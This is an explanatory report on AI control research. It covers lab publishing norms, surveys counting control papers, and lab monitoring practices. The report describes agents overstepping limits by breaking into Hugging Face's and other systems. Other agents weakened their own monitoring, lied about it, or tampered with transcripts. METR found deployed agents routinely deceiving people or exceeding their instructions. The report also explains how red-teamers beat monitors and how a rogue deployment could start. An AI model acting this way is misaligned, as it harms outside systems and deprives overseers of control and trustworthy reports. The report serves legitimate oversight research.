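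*On closed-door AI safety research* summarises an April 2025 *Financial Times* article, which reported that Google DeepMind researchers faced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and had to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former staff said the company was especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look bad. The article presented these as recent changes, so they may have come too late to affect the survey, which ended in July 2024. The post also includes more favourable accounts from two people at Anthropic. One said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even at commercial cost, though it did not publish everything. The other said more recently that researchers were generally free to publish but weighed the benefit against the effort.

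### How much companies disclosed in 2026

The evidence from 2026 mostly concerns what outside evaluators may publish, not companies' own papers, though many of the same secrets are involved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot make all its safety-relevant information public, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's answer is to let evaluators see much more than the public does and report their conclusions.

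According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI also sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, even though both had recently promised them independence. A person familiar with earlier dealings told Reuters that information the labs regard as crucial intellectual property can also be needed to judge a model's risk. Stan (2026) gives the companies' replies in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose what to publish, but it kept a right to review and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports and usually removed secret details.

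Two METR assessments suggest that companies guard some subjects more closely than others. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. The companies could remove their own confidential details but could not veto the report, and METR said the removed material was not important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. In November, METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

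This contrast fits the idea that companies have less commercial reason to hide control work than to hide how they build better models. The comparison is rough because the first report covered four companies, any of which could have withdrawn without public notice. METR also acknowledges dropping some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

Outside researchers still complain that developers share too little information. In the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* (2026), 72% of the independent AI researchers surveyed called developers' lack of transparency a major barrier to their work. The respondents belonged to a coalition that campaigns on this issue, and they study many kinds of harm, so the figure is weak evidence about control in particular.

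### When the adversary can read the paper

Publishing control research might help the attacker, because the attacker is a model and developers train models on enormous amounts of public text. *When Publishing Safety Research Makes AI More Dangerous* compares publication to letting a model see the questions before a test.

The philosophical version of this argument appears in *Don't talk about the AGI control problem*, which summarises a paper in *Philosophical Studies*. The paper gives two reasons for secrecy: a misaligned system could learn from published plans how to defeat them, and open discussion of how to control it might make people look threatening. Its author thinks both reasons probably extend to alignment research, though less directly, but reaches no firm conclusion about whether researchers should adopt secrecy. The paper is about superintelligent systems, but a weaker model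 would also get past a measure more easily if it had read about it.

A separate concern is that writing about AI misbehaviour could encourage it. *Consider keeping your threat models private* describes an experiment by Hu and colleagues, who trained models on statements that AI systems exploit flaws in how people score their work. The models became more likely to exploit such flaws, although the statements included no examples to copy. The subtitle of *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) likewise attributes "self-fulfilling (mis)alignment" to AI discourse. The concern applies to alignment papers and science fiction as well as control research, since they also describe AI systems that turn against people. Alex Turner, who coined the term "self-fulfilling misalignment", does not want pessimists to stop sharing their views, and doubts that their silence would matter among trillions of words of training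 text. He suggests filtering the training data instead.

There is also a long-standing case for openness. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) notes that ideas from computer security are easily used to argue for prompt and full disclosure of risky research. Disclosure helps most when defenders can repair a weakness once they know about it, and a lab can usually change its control measures faster than it can train a new model. If the measures hold against a red team that has full knowledge of them, the lab loses little by publishing the general method, and it can keep the details of its set-up private.

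If a company kept its control method secret, other labs would have to invent their own or do without. It could instead share the method with them privately. In March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. *On closed-door AI safety research* reports that, as far as public information shows, the agreement did not cover solutions such as control techniques. None of the current and former employees quoted in that post mentioned models reading the research as a reason for holding it back, so this concern probably does little to explain why the survey found no control papers from leading AI companies in 2024.

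## What later counts of safety research show about control

The 2024 survey covered three companies and stopped months after the term "AI control" came into use. Later counts cover more organisations and more years, so they can show whether control research was still rare after researchers had time to take it up. Their figures vary widely, depending on where the compilers looked and what they counted as control.

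### Nine control papers out of 2,328

In 2026 a team used a language model to classify the 55,794 papers that three large machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, had accepted since 2019. The count excludes NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. The model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as mainly about safety, about ethics and fairness, about reliability, or about AI in general. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety research and sorted each into one of 17 categories.

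The control category had nine papers, compared with 657 for interpretability, 457 for alignment training, 298 for adversarial robustness and 286 for red-teaming. Only strategy and forecasting, model organisms, biological risk and AI welfare had fewer.

The subject's newness explains this result less well than it explains why the 2024 survey found no control papers. Of the 2,328 safety papers at these conferences, 2,113 (91%) date from 2024 or later, after Redwood Research had coined the term "AI control". Still, papers take time to appear. *ControlConf 2026* describes control in the spring of 2025 as mostly "scattered papers, a few blog posts" and two dedicated teams, so the field would have had little to submit to the 2025 conferences.

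Most of the growth in conference safety papers came from researchers outside the established safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to a safety organisation or funder that the team tracked. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers that the team could check in full had such a link. Outside researchers may be more likely to study robustness or interpretability, which were already popular subjects in machine learning, than control, which a small non-profit introduced as an agenda in late 2023.

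The nine papers are therefore evidence about the whole field, but provide little evidence about the labs. Google DeepMind staff helped write 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI staff 74 and Anthropic staff 51. Together, these make up at most a tenth of the total. Google DeepMind led 42 of its 107 papers.

### How far the boundary moves the figure

The three-conference count has separate categories for control, monitoring (53 papers) and safeguards (199 papers). A reader could reasonably regard some of the monitoring and safeguards papers as control research. The share of safety papers about control then depends on which categories the reader includes:

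- Control alone: 9 ÷ 2,328 = 0.4%
- Control and monitoring: 62 ÷ 2,328 = 2.7%
- Control, monitoring and safeguards: 261 ÷ 2,328 = 11.2%

Control is one of the smallest categories in safety research under the narrowest definition, but it would be the fifth largest, just behind red-teaming, under the widest.

Including monitoring makes sense because control depends heavily on it. But people also monitor AI systems for ordinary mistakes and misuse, so some of the 53 papers probably have little to do with misaligned models.

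Including all the safeguards papers is much harder to justify. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) describes safeguards as layers of defence that detect and block jailbreaks, prompt injections and other harmful behaviour. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material the model will read. Both are attacks by people, whereas control has to work against the model itself.

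Some safeguards would work against both kinds of adversary, so leaving them all out would be too strict. Suppose that one in ten of the safeguards papers also deals with misaligned models. Adding those 20 papers to control and monitoring gives:

82 ÷ 2,328 = 3.5%

If half of them counted as control, the share would be 7%. It would be 11.2% only if all of them counted, which is very unlikely given what most safeguards are for.

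The same count has 34 papers on scheming and deception, which are better left out of the total for control and monitoring. A paper can show that models can deceive people, which is a reason to want control measures, without proposing or testing any. Adding these papers would bring the total to 4.1%.

The team's overview names the 17 categories but does not define them. The definitions are in the language model's prompts, which the team released with its code. They matter for papers about monitoring a model that may be trying to cause harm, which fit both control and monitoring but can go in only one category. The combined figure for the two categories is safer to quote than the figure for control alone, because it does not depend on how the language model divided such papers between them.

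Sorting errors could easily change a total as small as nine. If the language model had put half of all control papers in other categories, the true total would be 18, still under 1% of safety papers. For control to reach even 5%, the model would have had to misplace 107 of 116 control papers, which is hard to believe unless the prompt defined control very narrowly.

### "Capability control" without control research

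Silva and Oduro (2026) argue in *Whose Safety?* that AI safety neglects racism against Black people. To find out what safety researchers work on, they used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including the same three, from 2020 to 2025. They found 2,182 papers on safety.

The results group 19 categories under seven headings, two of which contain the word "control" and could easily mislead someone looking for control research. The 398 papers under "Capability Control & Unlearning" are all about alignment training, and the 549 under "Robustness, Defense & Systemic Control" are about red-teaming and adversarial robustness. Together, these two headings account for 43% of all the safety papers.

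Silva and Oduro place two papers in a category called "Control", under a heading for threat modelling and evaluations. Monitoring, which has 18 papers, is under the heading for interpretability.

Silva and Oduro report that work on robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. They describe this as a shift from understanding models to attacking and constraining them. Most of these papers are about red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards, so the increase was not a rise in control research.

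With the same three boundaries as before, their figures are:

| Categories included | Three-conference count | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|
| Control alone | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Control and monitoring | 62 (2.7%) | 20 (0.9%) |
| Control, monitoring and safeguards | 261 (11.2%) | 144 (6.6%) |

The two counts agree that control is rare, but they are not independent. They share about 41,000 papers, both teams used DeepSeek language models, and Silva and Oduro's 19 categories include all 17 from the three-conference count. If the shared categories or the models tend to miss control papers, both counts would be too low.

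Silva and Oduro tested their sorting by having a model from another family sort a sample of the papers. It assigned the same heading to 85% of them, which is good agreement for seven headings. But the test provides almost no evidence about the control category, because two papers are too few to estimate how often the models miss a control paper.

Silva and Oduro counted two control papers, while the other team counted nine. Control research may have grown rapidly in 2026, or the two teams' models may have classified a few papers differently, and the totals are not enough to tell which. Silva and Oduro's ten conferences include the three in the other count, so if both teams' models had sorted papers the same way, no more than two of the nine could date from 2020 to 2025. The other seven or more would almost certainly come from 2026, an incomplete year, since the term did not exist in 2019.

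The number of safety papers also depends on how safety is defined. Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition centred on catastrophic risk, misuse and loss of control. They compared their results with *Mind the Gap!*, in which Roytburg and Miller (2026) used a broader definition that included robustness and uncertainty. Silva and Oduro's model classified only 27% of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety research as safety. The broader definition would make control's share of safety research even smaller, though the number of control papers would stay the same.

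### Preprints, posts and software

Counts of conference papers leave out much of the work on control. Arb Research's annual catalogue of about 800 links includes blog posts as well as papers. Its researchers compiled the 2025 edition by going through every arXiv paper on alignment and every post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site, and spent about two hours on each entry.

The catalogue lists 22 outputs on control, 17 on monitoring models' written reasoning and 6 on safeguards. Although it mostly covers a single year, it has more than twice as many control outputs as the three-conference count, which covered eight years of papers. The 22 outputs make up a little under 3% of the catalogue's links, but this share is rough because some links lead to background material and some outputs appear more than once.

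The order of the three categories is also reversed. At the conferences, safeguards have by far the most papers and control the fewest, whereas in the catalogue control has the most outputs and safeguards the fewest. This is partly because Arb Research leaves out most work on misuse, which safeguards are mainly meant to prevent. It also describes each list as "some outputs" and does not claim that the lists are complete. The number of outputs listed is a poor guide to effort. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of 5 to 50 people work full time on control, 10 to 100 on monitoring written reasoning, and more than 100 on safeguards, the category with the fewest outputs.

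The new estimate for control is too wide to show growth, because its range includes the 2024 edition's figure of nine people.

The control list includes papers, posts, software for running experiments and a government funding programme. Seven titles concern safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and not all of these are specifically about control. One paper is also on the list for monitoring written reasoning. Another may be on the control list only because its title contains the word "control", in the phrase "instrumental control", which means an AI agent's incentive to influence something in its surroundings.

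Eight of the titles use "control" in Redwood Research's sense. Some explicit control papers don't have the word in their titles, so the number of explicit control papers is probably higher. But the figure of 22 depends on a generous definition and on including posts and preprints.

The website version, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), also divides research on deception into narrower categories than the conference counts do. It lists 13 outputs on tests for deception, 7 on tests for scheming and 9 on tests for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly. Adding these to the 22 control outputs would give 51 and more than double the apparent size of the control field, but most of the added research is about detecting these behaviors, not containing them.

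Preprints matter because there are so many of them. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field published in 2026, searched arXiv for phrases specific to safety and found 3,813 different papers from 2025, while the three-conference count found 744. The definitions differ, and many of the conference papers are also on arXiv, but the comparison suggests that most safety papers do not appear at these conferences. One reason is that the conferences accept only 20% to 30% of submissions. Control researchers at non-profits and government institutes may also have less reason than academics to submit their work.

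*A Genealogy of AI Safety* describes control as a rising field but warns against relying on searches for it. The phrase "AI control" brings in irrelevant papers, and a paper that matches several subjects counts towards each. For example, the total for interpretability fell several-fold when the author stopped searching for the bare word "interpretability".

The same history treats AI control as Redwood's field and records funding for it from 2021, including a $9.4 million grant to Redwood that year. Counting grants from before the term existed makes sense in a history of the organisation, but it makes spending on control appear to start two years before the agenda was named.

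Another way to find papers is to follow citations. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* began with about 350 papers, collected around 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and used Anthropic's Claude to pick out the ones on safety. The resulting database has close to 4,000 papers. Its compiler warns that the database favours work related to the starting papers and under-represents blog posts. Redwood's early essays on control are the kind of work such a search would miss.

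### What companies publish about systems in use

Control mostly concerns deployed models, so a shortage of company research on them would be relevant. Strauss and colleagues looked for such a shortage in 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They classed 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing models before release.

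The search also covered papers on areas where deployed systems pose high risks, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and factual errors. Only 4% of the company papers dealt with any of these, compared with 6% of the university papers. Both percentages are out of all of each group's generative AI papers, not just those on safety. Four papers in the whole database addressed moderating and filtering AI output.

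This supports the view that companies publish little about what happens after release. But it is weak evidence about control, because the search terms covered harm to users, customers and the public. A paper on stopping an AI agent from sabotaging its developer would probably have matched none of them. Strauss and colleagues mainly worry that commercial pressure leads companies to neglect everyday harms, and think attention to existential risk has made this worse. A company could respond to their criticism by publishing far more about medical errors and misinformation while still publishing nothing on control.

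In January 2026 a simpler count covered 59 posts listed on OpenAI's website, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers on Google DeepMind's. It used a language model to estimate from each title how likely the item was to be about safety. The share of safety research had fallen steadily at Anthropic, risen at OpenAI and risen slightly at Google DeepMind.

One reader pointed out that the count had missed the many safety posts Anthropic publishes on a separate alignment website, and listed 15 examples. Another said that Google DeepMind's total includes much scientific work unrelated to language models. The same reader objected that labs rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, so the share of publications about safety cannot show how much of a lab's effort goes into safety.

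To illustrate the last objection, a hypothetical lab that publishes 20 safety papers and 80 others has a safety share of 20%. If it starts keeping 60 of the others secret, the share rises to 50%, although the lab is doing no more safety research. The count's author agreed to add the missing Anthropic posts in a second version, but had expected labs' successful research to become public after about six months. The author had also warned from the start that the link between publications and priorities was doubtful. The count has no category for control, so even a corrected version would show only whether safety research in general was growing.

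### Categories come before the counting

Strauss and colleagues used "control" as one of the search terms for finding possible safety papers, but none of their eight categories is about control. Their language model could put each paper in only one category, and it might have put a control paper under alignment (which included deception and power-seeking), the safety of AI agents, or security. The database may contain control papers, but there is no way to tell how many from the published totals.

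*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) is a clearer case, because its categories were public before its results. Navaie registered a plan to examine how often alignment papers follow good scientific practice, such as citing an independent check of their main claim. The plan divides at least 30 papers among four areas: training on human feedback, red-teaming and safety evaluation, interpretability, and robustness. None of the ten papers in a pilot study cited an independent check.

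Navaie was not trying to measure how common each subject is, so leaving out control was not a mistake. But a control paper could enter the sample only under another subject, most likely red-teaming. If someone used the sample to describe what safety researchers study, control would be missing because the sampling plan left it out, however many control papers existed.

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) tracks research trends using a definition of AI safety that includes control. The definition, which ETO developed with experts at CSET, covers research on making AI systems do what they are meant to do, with few harmful side effects, under real-world conditions. It lists ten kinds of research that normally qualify, including "monitoring and control of AI systems".

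ETO's staff used this definition to label articles, and the labels helped train a program that sorts English-language AI articles. The program classifies articles only by whether they are about safety, so the safety total can include control papers but does not show how many. The phrase "monitoring and control" could also cover supervising a factory robot that nobody suspects of working against its owner. ETO says its definition is broad by design and its figures are estimates.

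The definition also excludes some early writing on control. It leaves out research agendas and is less likely to include articles that mainly reframe a problem, as Redwood's first essays on control did.

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), an international statement of research priorities for AI safety, uses the word "control" most broadly. "Control: Monitoring & Intervention" is one of its three main areas, alongside risk assessment and the development of trustworthy systems. This area includes monitoring the wider AI ecosystem and research on making society more resilient. By this definition, a study of how AI models spread through the economy could count as control research. Silva and Oduro drew on the same document for their categories and still found only two papers in the category they called "Control".

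### Where the counts agree

| Count | What it covers | Who or what sorted it | Place for control | Control total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-conference count | 55,794 papers, 2019 to 2026 | Language model | One of 17 categories | 9 of 2,328 safety papers |
| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 papers from ten conferences, 2020 to 2025 | Language models | One of 19 categories | 2 of 2,182 safety papers |
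| Arb Research | Papers, posts and other outputs, mostly from 2025 | Researchers | Its own entry | 22 of about 800 links |
| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 papers from companies and universities, 2020 to March 2025 | Search terms and a language model | None | No figure |
| January 2026 count | 378 items on three labs' websites | Language model | None | No figure |
| ETO | English-language AI articles | Program trained with the help of staff labels | Part of the definition of safety | No figure |

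In all three counts that measure control, it makes up at most about 3% of safety research when defined as measures against misaligned models. Much more research goes into understanding and training models. These findings hold across different years, for both posts and papers, and whether people or language models did the sorting. A poorly chosen definition could explain one low figure, but it is unlikely to explain all three.

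The much higher figures result from how the counts define control, and they aren't evidence of more research on containing misaligned models. The 11.2% in the three-conference count includes defences against misuse, and the 43% in Silva and Oduro's results comes from headings that have the word "control" in them but no control papers under them.

The gap between the conference counts and Arb Research's catalogue is partly real. The catalogue defines control broadly, which explains some of the gap, but it also includes posts, preprints and software that no conference count could find. Control looks smallest in counts limited to peer-reviewed papers.

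None of the three later counts gives a separate total for control research by companies. The 2024 survey did, but it only covered research up to July of that year. The later counts show that control is still a small field, but not whether Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have begun to publish more of it.

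## What companies and governments now do about control

A company can check its agents for sabotage every day without writing a paper about it. Evidence of this work comes from company announcements, reports by the few outsiders companies have let inside, and incidents companies have disclosed. By the end of 2026, this evidence left little doubt that leading labs were using control measures. It also showed serious weaknesses in some of those measures.

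### Teams and measures inside the labs

Arb Research's catalogue for 2025 lists a control team at Anthropic, under Ethan Perez, and a loss-of-control team at Google DeepMind, which works on control and alignment evaluations. According to *ControlConf 2026*, Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute had dedicated control teams in spring 2025.

Team names are only a rough guide to which companies work on control. Arb Research lists no control team at OpenAI, but includes the company among those working on control. Anthropic's page about its alignment team, *Alignment*, describes work on the models and on "the safety structures we build around them", and the second comes close to control. Probably few people at any of the labs work on control. Arb Research puts safety staff below 5% of the total at each of the five large labs it covers, and control is only one of their subjects.

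Monitoring is the control measure with the most public evidence. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains how companies monitor agents that help with their own safety research and model training. A separate AI model reads records of what the agents did and flags anything suspicious. A person then decides whether there is a real problem and what to do about it. Because these checks happen after the agent has acted, they could uncover sabotage of a research project that takes weeks, but would be too late to stop an agent from deleting a database.

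By April 2026, OpenAI was using some of its most capable models to monitor its internal coding agents. These monitors can read the agents' written reasoning, and they have found several kinds of misbehaviour other than scheming. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes several layers of automated checks followed by a human response, so that people can intervene before an incident gets worse. OpenAI tests this system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and uses red teams. The simulated attacks are especially important for control because a company that has never observed a scheming agent has no real cases for measuring how often it catches one. It has to invent them, and the accuracy of the measurement depends on the quality of the invented attacks.

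OpenAI has also given up some computing power and time for this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had moved a lot of computing power to alignment research and "these new monitoring systems", according to the newsletter thezvi. Heath reported that OpenAI had paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and was holding back a larger training run until new safeguards were in place. The opening speaker at the 2026 control conference had questioned whether labs would trade capability for safety. OpenAI's decision is some evidence that one lab will, though a two-week pause is a small sacrifice.

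Anthropic has put a similar measure into its programming agent, Claude Code. In "auto mode", a model decides whether the agent may take each action, so the user no longer has to approve every command. *ControlConf 2026* calls the systems that labs are releasing "control-like". That qualified term is fair here, because customers want such a check mainly to prevent careless mistakes, and success at that is weak evidence that it would stop an agent trying to get past it. Because the check also replaces a person's judgement with a model's, whether it makes the agent safer depends on how carefully users were reading the commands they approved.

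The conference summary also reports that Anthropic and Meta have included sabotage evaluations in recent system cards. In these tests, an agent has a main task and a hidden second one, and the company measures whether the agent can complete the hidden task without a monitor noticing. These are control evaluations in Redwood's sense. Anthropic has written about the subject at greater length in separate risk reports. The evaluator METR's list of its own publications, *Updates*, includes reviews of a pilot sabotage risk report from summer 2025, a second report on Claude Opus 4.6, and the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

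Anthropic now also publishes a measure of how well it oversees its agents' actions. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this alongside measures of how much AI research AI systems do and how the company divides its computing power. If Anthropic keeps publishing the figures, outsiders could see whether oversight keeps up as AI does more of the research. For now, they have to trust a measure that the company designed and reports itself.

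### What outside testers found

In early 2026 Anthropic let David Rein, a METR researcher, spend three weeks attacking part of its internal monitoring and security systems. METR (2026) reports that Rein had substantial access to internal systems and information, and that Anthropic's staff answered questions throughout. Rein found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. METR judged that none severely undermined the main claims of the sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6.

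METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives a less reassuring account of the same test. Rein, acting in place of a misaligned model, defeated the existing monitors with only modest effort. But nobody was monitoring Rein's notes, and METR thinks that monitors reading them would have caught the attack almost immediately. METR also concluded that models of the time would have found it very hard to do what Rein did.

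This reassurance depends on models having to write down their plans. METR found in early 2026 that the most advanced models did rely on written reasoning for hard tasks. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI reported changes in their newest models that make monitoring their written reasoning harder. Any weaknesses that remain unfixed are therefore probably more dangerous now than when Rein found them.

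A monitor with known weaknesses can still be worth having if a misaligned model would need to act more than once. Suppose that a monitor has only a 30% chance of catching each harmful action. The chance that it catches at least one of ten is:

1 − 0.7^10 = 97%

This is a strong defence against a plan with many steps if the lab would withdraw the model after one detection, but a poor one against a single decisive action, which would go unnoticed 70% of the time. The 97% figure also depends on the monitor having an independent chance of catching each action. If the model used the same blind spot every time, the monitor might catch none of them.

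In its wider assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, from the same months, METR considered whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

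On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish, or to appear to have finished. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. The four companies probably had control in Redwood's sense, if only a large or lasting rogue deployment counts as unacceptable. But much of that control came from the limits of their models, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

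In October METR published a similar test of OpenAI. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring for misalignment, and they also found several new weaknesses. This was to be expected from skilled people with inside access. Repeated tests would be more informative, because they could show whether each new team has to work harder than the last to find weaknesses.

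Outsiders can still check only what companies let them see. Anthropic received Rein's full 26-page report, and some METR colleagues received a redacted version. METR published more of the findings in May. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that independent evaluators work inside companies and test specific claims about monitoring. The first three claims are that monitors cover every internal use of AI, would detect a rogue deployment, and are themselves trustworthy. Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

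Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. Funding for such work is also growing. METR announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, partly to evaluate monitoring systems.

### Incidents and warnings since July 2026

OpenAI had a gap in its monitoring coverage that July, when agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In its report on the breach, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), OpenAI said its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but that system was not running at the time. OpenAI had been monitoring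 its coding agents since at least the spring, but that monitoring did not cover the agents taking the test.

Henry heard the physicist Barak Shoshany cite the breach as proof that containment and monitoring do not work. Containment did fail, but Henry disagrees about monitoring because nobody had tried it on these agents. OpenAI's estimate supports his view, although the company made the estimate in hindsight and may have improved the system in response to the breach. The case also shows why a monitor's success rate means little on its own. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions by the agents it watches, but watches only half of the agents, would catch 45% overall if the unwatched agents were equally likely to do harm.

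Staff from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done. They worked mostly from about 1,300 transcripts, and METR found that the agents had tampered with some of them on a small scale. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for a test, and a configuration mistake in an outside evaluator's environment gave the models access to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of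 a narrow task. This fits Redwood's argument that serious harm requires both alignment and control to fail, because the models would have done no damage if they had been unwilling to attack real systems or had lacked internet access.

In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its safety monitoring in two cases during internal coding work, and that one had then falsely denied it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports the company's view that this could be a "benign" form of over-persistence, although it had no satisfying explanation. OpenAI is trying to make its monitoring harder to disable and is developing tests for this tendency. It did not rate the incidents among its most severe, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The agents' motives matter less for judging the monitoring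 than for judging the agents' alignment, because monitoring that an agent can weaken while merely trying to finish a job is unlikely to withstand one that is trying to defeat it.

Anthropic's newest monitors use interpretability tools to turn a model's internal activity into text. The company already runs them in production, but in December Lindsey wrote that they were not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. If models write out less of their reasoning, as Lindsey fears, the older kind of monitoring may weaken before the newer kind can replace it.

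*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said rapid advances had made unreleased models difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought this was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had downsides. It added that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

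The sources are anonymous and the article does not describe the tests, so readers cannot tell whether "control" meant what Redwood means by it. A model that escapes one test environment might still be controllable with better measures. In the responses Mills reports, neither company disputes that the models were hard to contain. Redwood had hoped that labs could get a lot of useful work out of AI before any system became uncontrollable. Labs are already getting some of that work. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If Mills's sources are right, the labs may have less time to benefit from such work than Redwood hoped.

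Employees are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. This would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but it would make control more important because agents inside a lab may have access to its research, its computers and the training of their own successors.

### How public bodies classify control

The Singapore Consensus of 2025 makes control one of its three main research areas. The 2024 survey had listed it as one of eleven categories and found no papers on it from leading AI companies. Control is more prominent in the Singapore Consensus partly because that document defines it much more broadly. A government could follow the document closely and fund plenty of "control" research without funding any work on misaligned models inside labs.

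The British AI Security Institute uses narrower categories but does not always file relevant work under control. For example, its December 2026 primer on monitoring appears under "Model Transparency". The institute defines monitorability there as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. It wants monitoring to detect ordinary mistakes as well as unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. Much of this work would help contain a misaligned model, but someone counting the institute's publications by topic could easily miss it. The 2024 survey had the same problem with company papers it classified as human feedback.

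### Legal duties on models that evade oversight

The 2024 survey's finding that no regulation was specific to control was out of date within about a year.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must address the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The law also requires developers to report certain incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

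The condition about catastrophe could exclude many incidents that control researchers would want to know about. In one of OpenAI's October cases, an agent weakened the monitoring and then denied doing so. OpenAI did not consider the October incidents among its most severe, so it could have concluded that the law did not require a report. The public learned of them because the company chose to publish them.

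The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers loss of control, one of four risks that companies signing its safety chapter must assess. The code defines this as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signing is voluntary, but gives companies a way to show they meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Arb Research lists SB 53 as a legal obligation for all five large labs in its catalogue. It lists the European code for four of them, one of which is covered only for safety.

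Neither text specifies which control measures a company must use or requires it to publish research papers. A company could still argue that its models are too weak to cause a catastrophe even without oversight. As that argument becomes harder to make, companies will have more reason to show that their control measures work. They can do this in a framework or risk report, which regulators will read, rather than in a research paper. Regulation may therefore lead to more control work but not many more papers.

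### Whether the survey's forecast came true

Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would be more likely to take up control if outside researchers showed it was promising. Companies' use of control has clearly grown. In 2024 Google DeepMind's safety team mentioned control only among its future plans, and by 2026 the company had a loss-of-control team and a published roadmap. *ControlConf 2026* describes control moving within a year from mostly a research conversation to systems in use at leading labs. Some of the apparent growth may come from greater openness, because nobody measured in 2024 what companies were doing privately. But Altman described OpenAI's monitoring systems as new, so openness cannot explain all of it.

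The survey was only partly right about the cause of these changes. Outside researchers did help, and companies have built on Redwood's work and let its staff test their systems. But several of the most visible changes followed problems with the companies' own models. OpenAI slowed its training after unreleased models showed what Altman called "various degrees of misalignment", and Anthropic changed its security practices in the month after it disclosed the July incidents. Delaney and colleagues had predicted this kind of pressure for research on power-seeking, but not for control.

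There is also good evidence that companies now publish more outside of papers. Google DeepMind's roadmap, Anthropic's sabotage risk reports and OpenAI's description of its monitoring all came out after the survey. Arb Research notes that OpenAI's system cards, at around 60 pages each, now contain a large amount of the company's public safety work. A new survey using the 2024 rules would probably miss most of this material.

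The evidence for papers is much thinner. Arb Research's lists for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic contain 48 outputs from 2025, some of them posts. Judging by their titles, at least four concern monitoring models for misbehaviour or testing them for sabotage:

4 ÷ 48 = 8%

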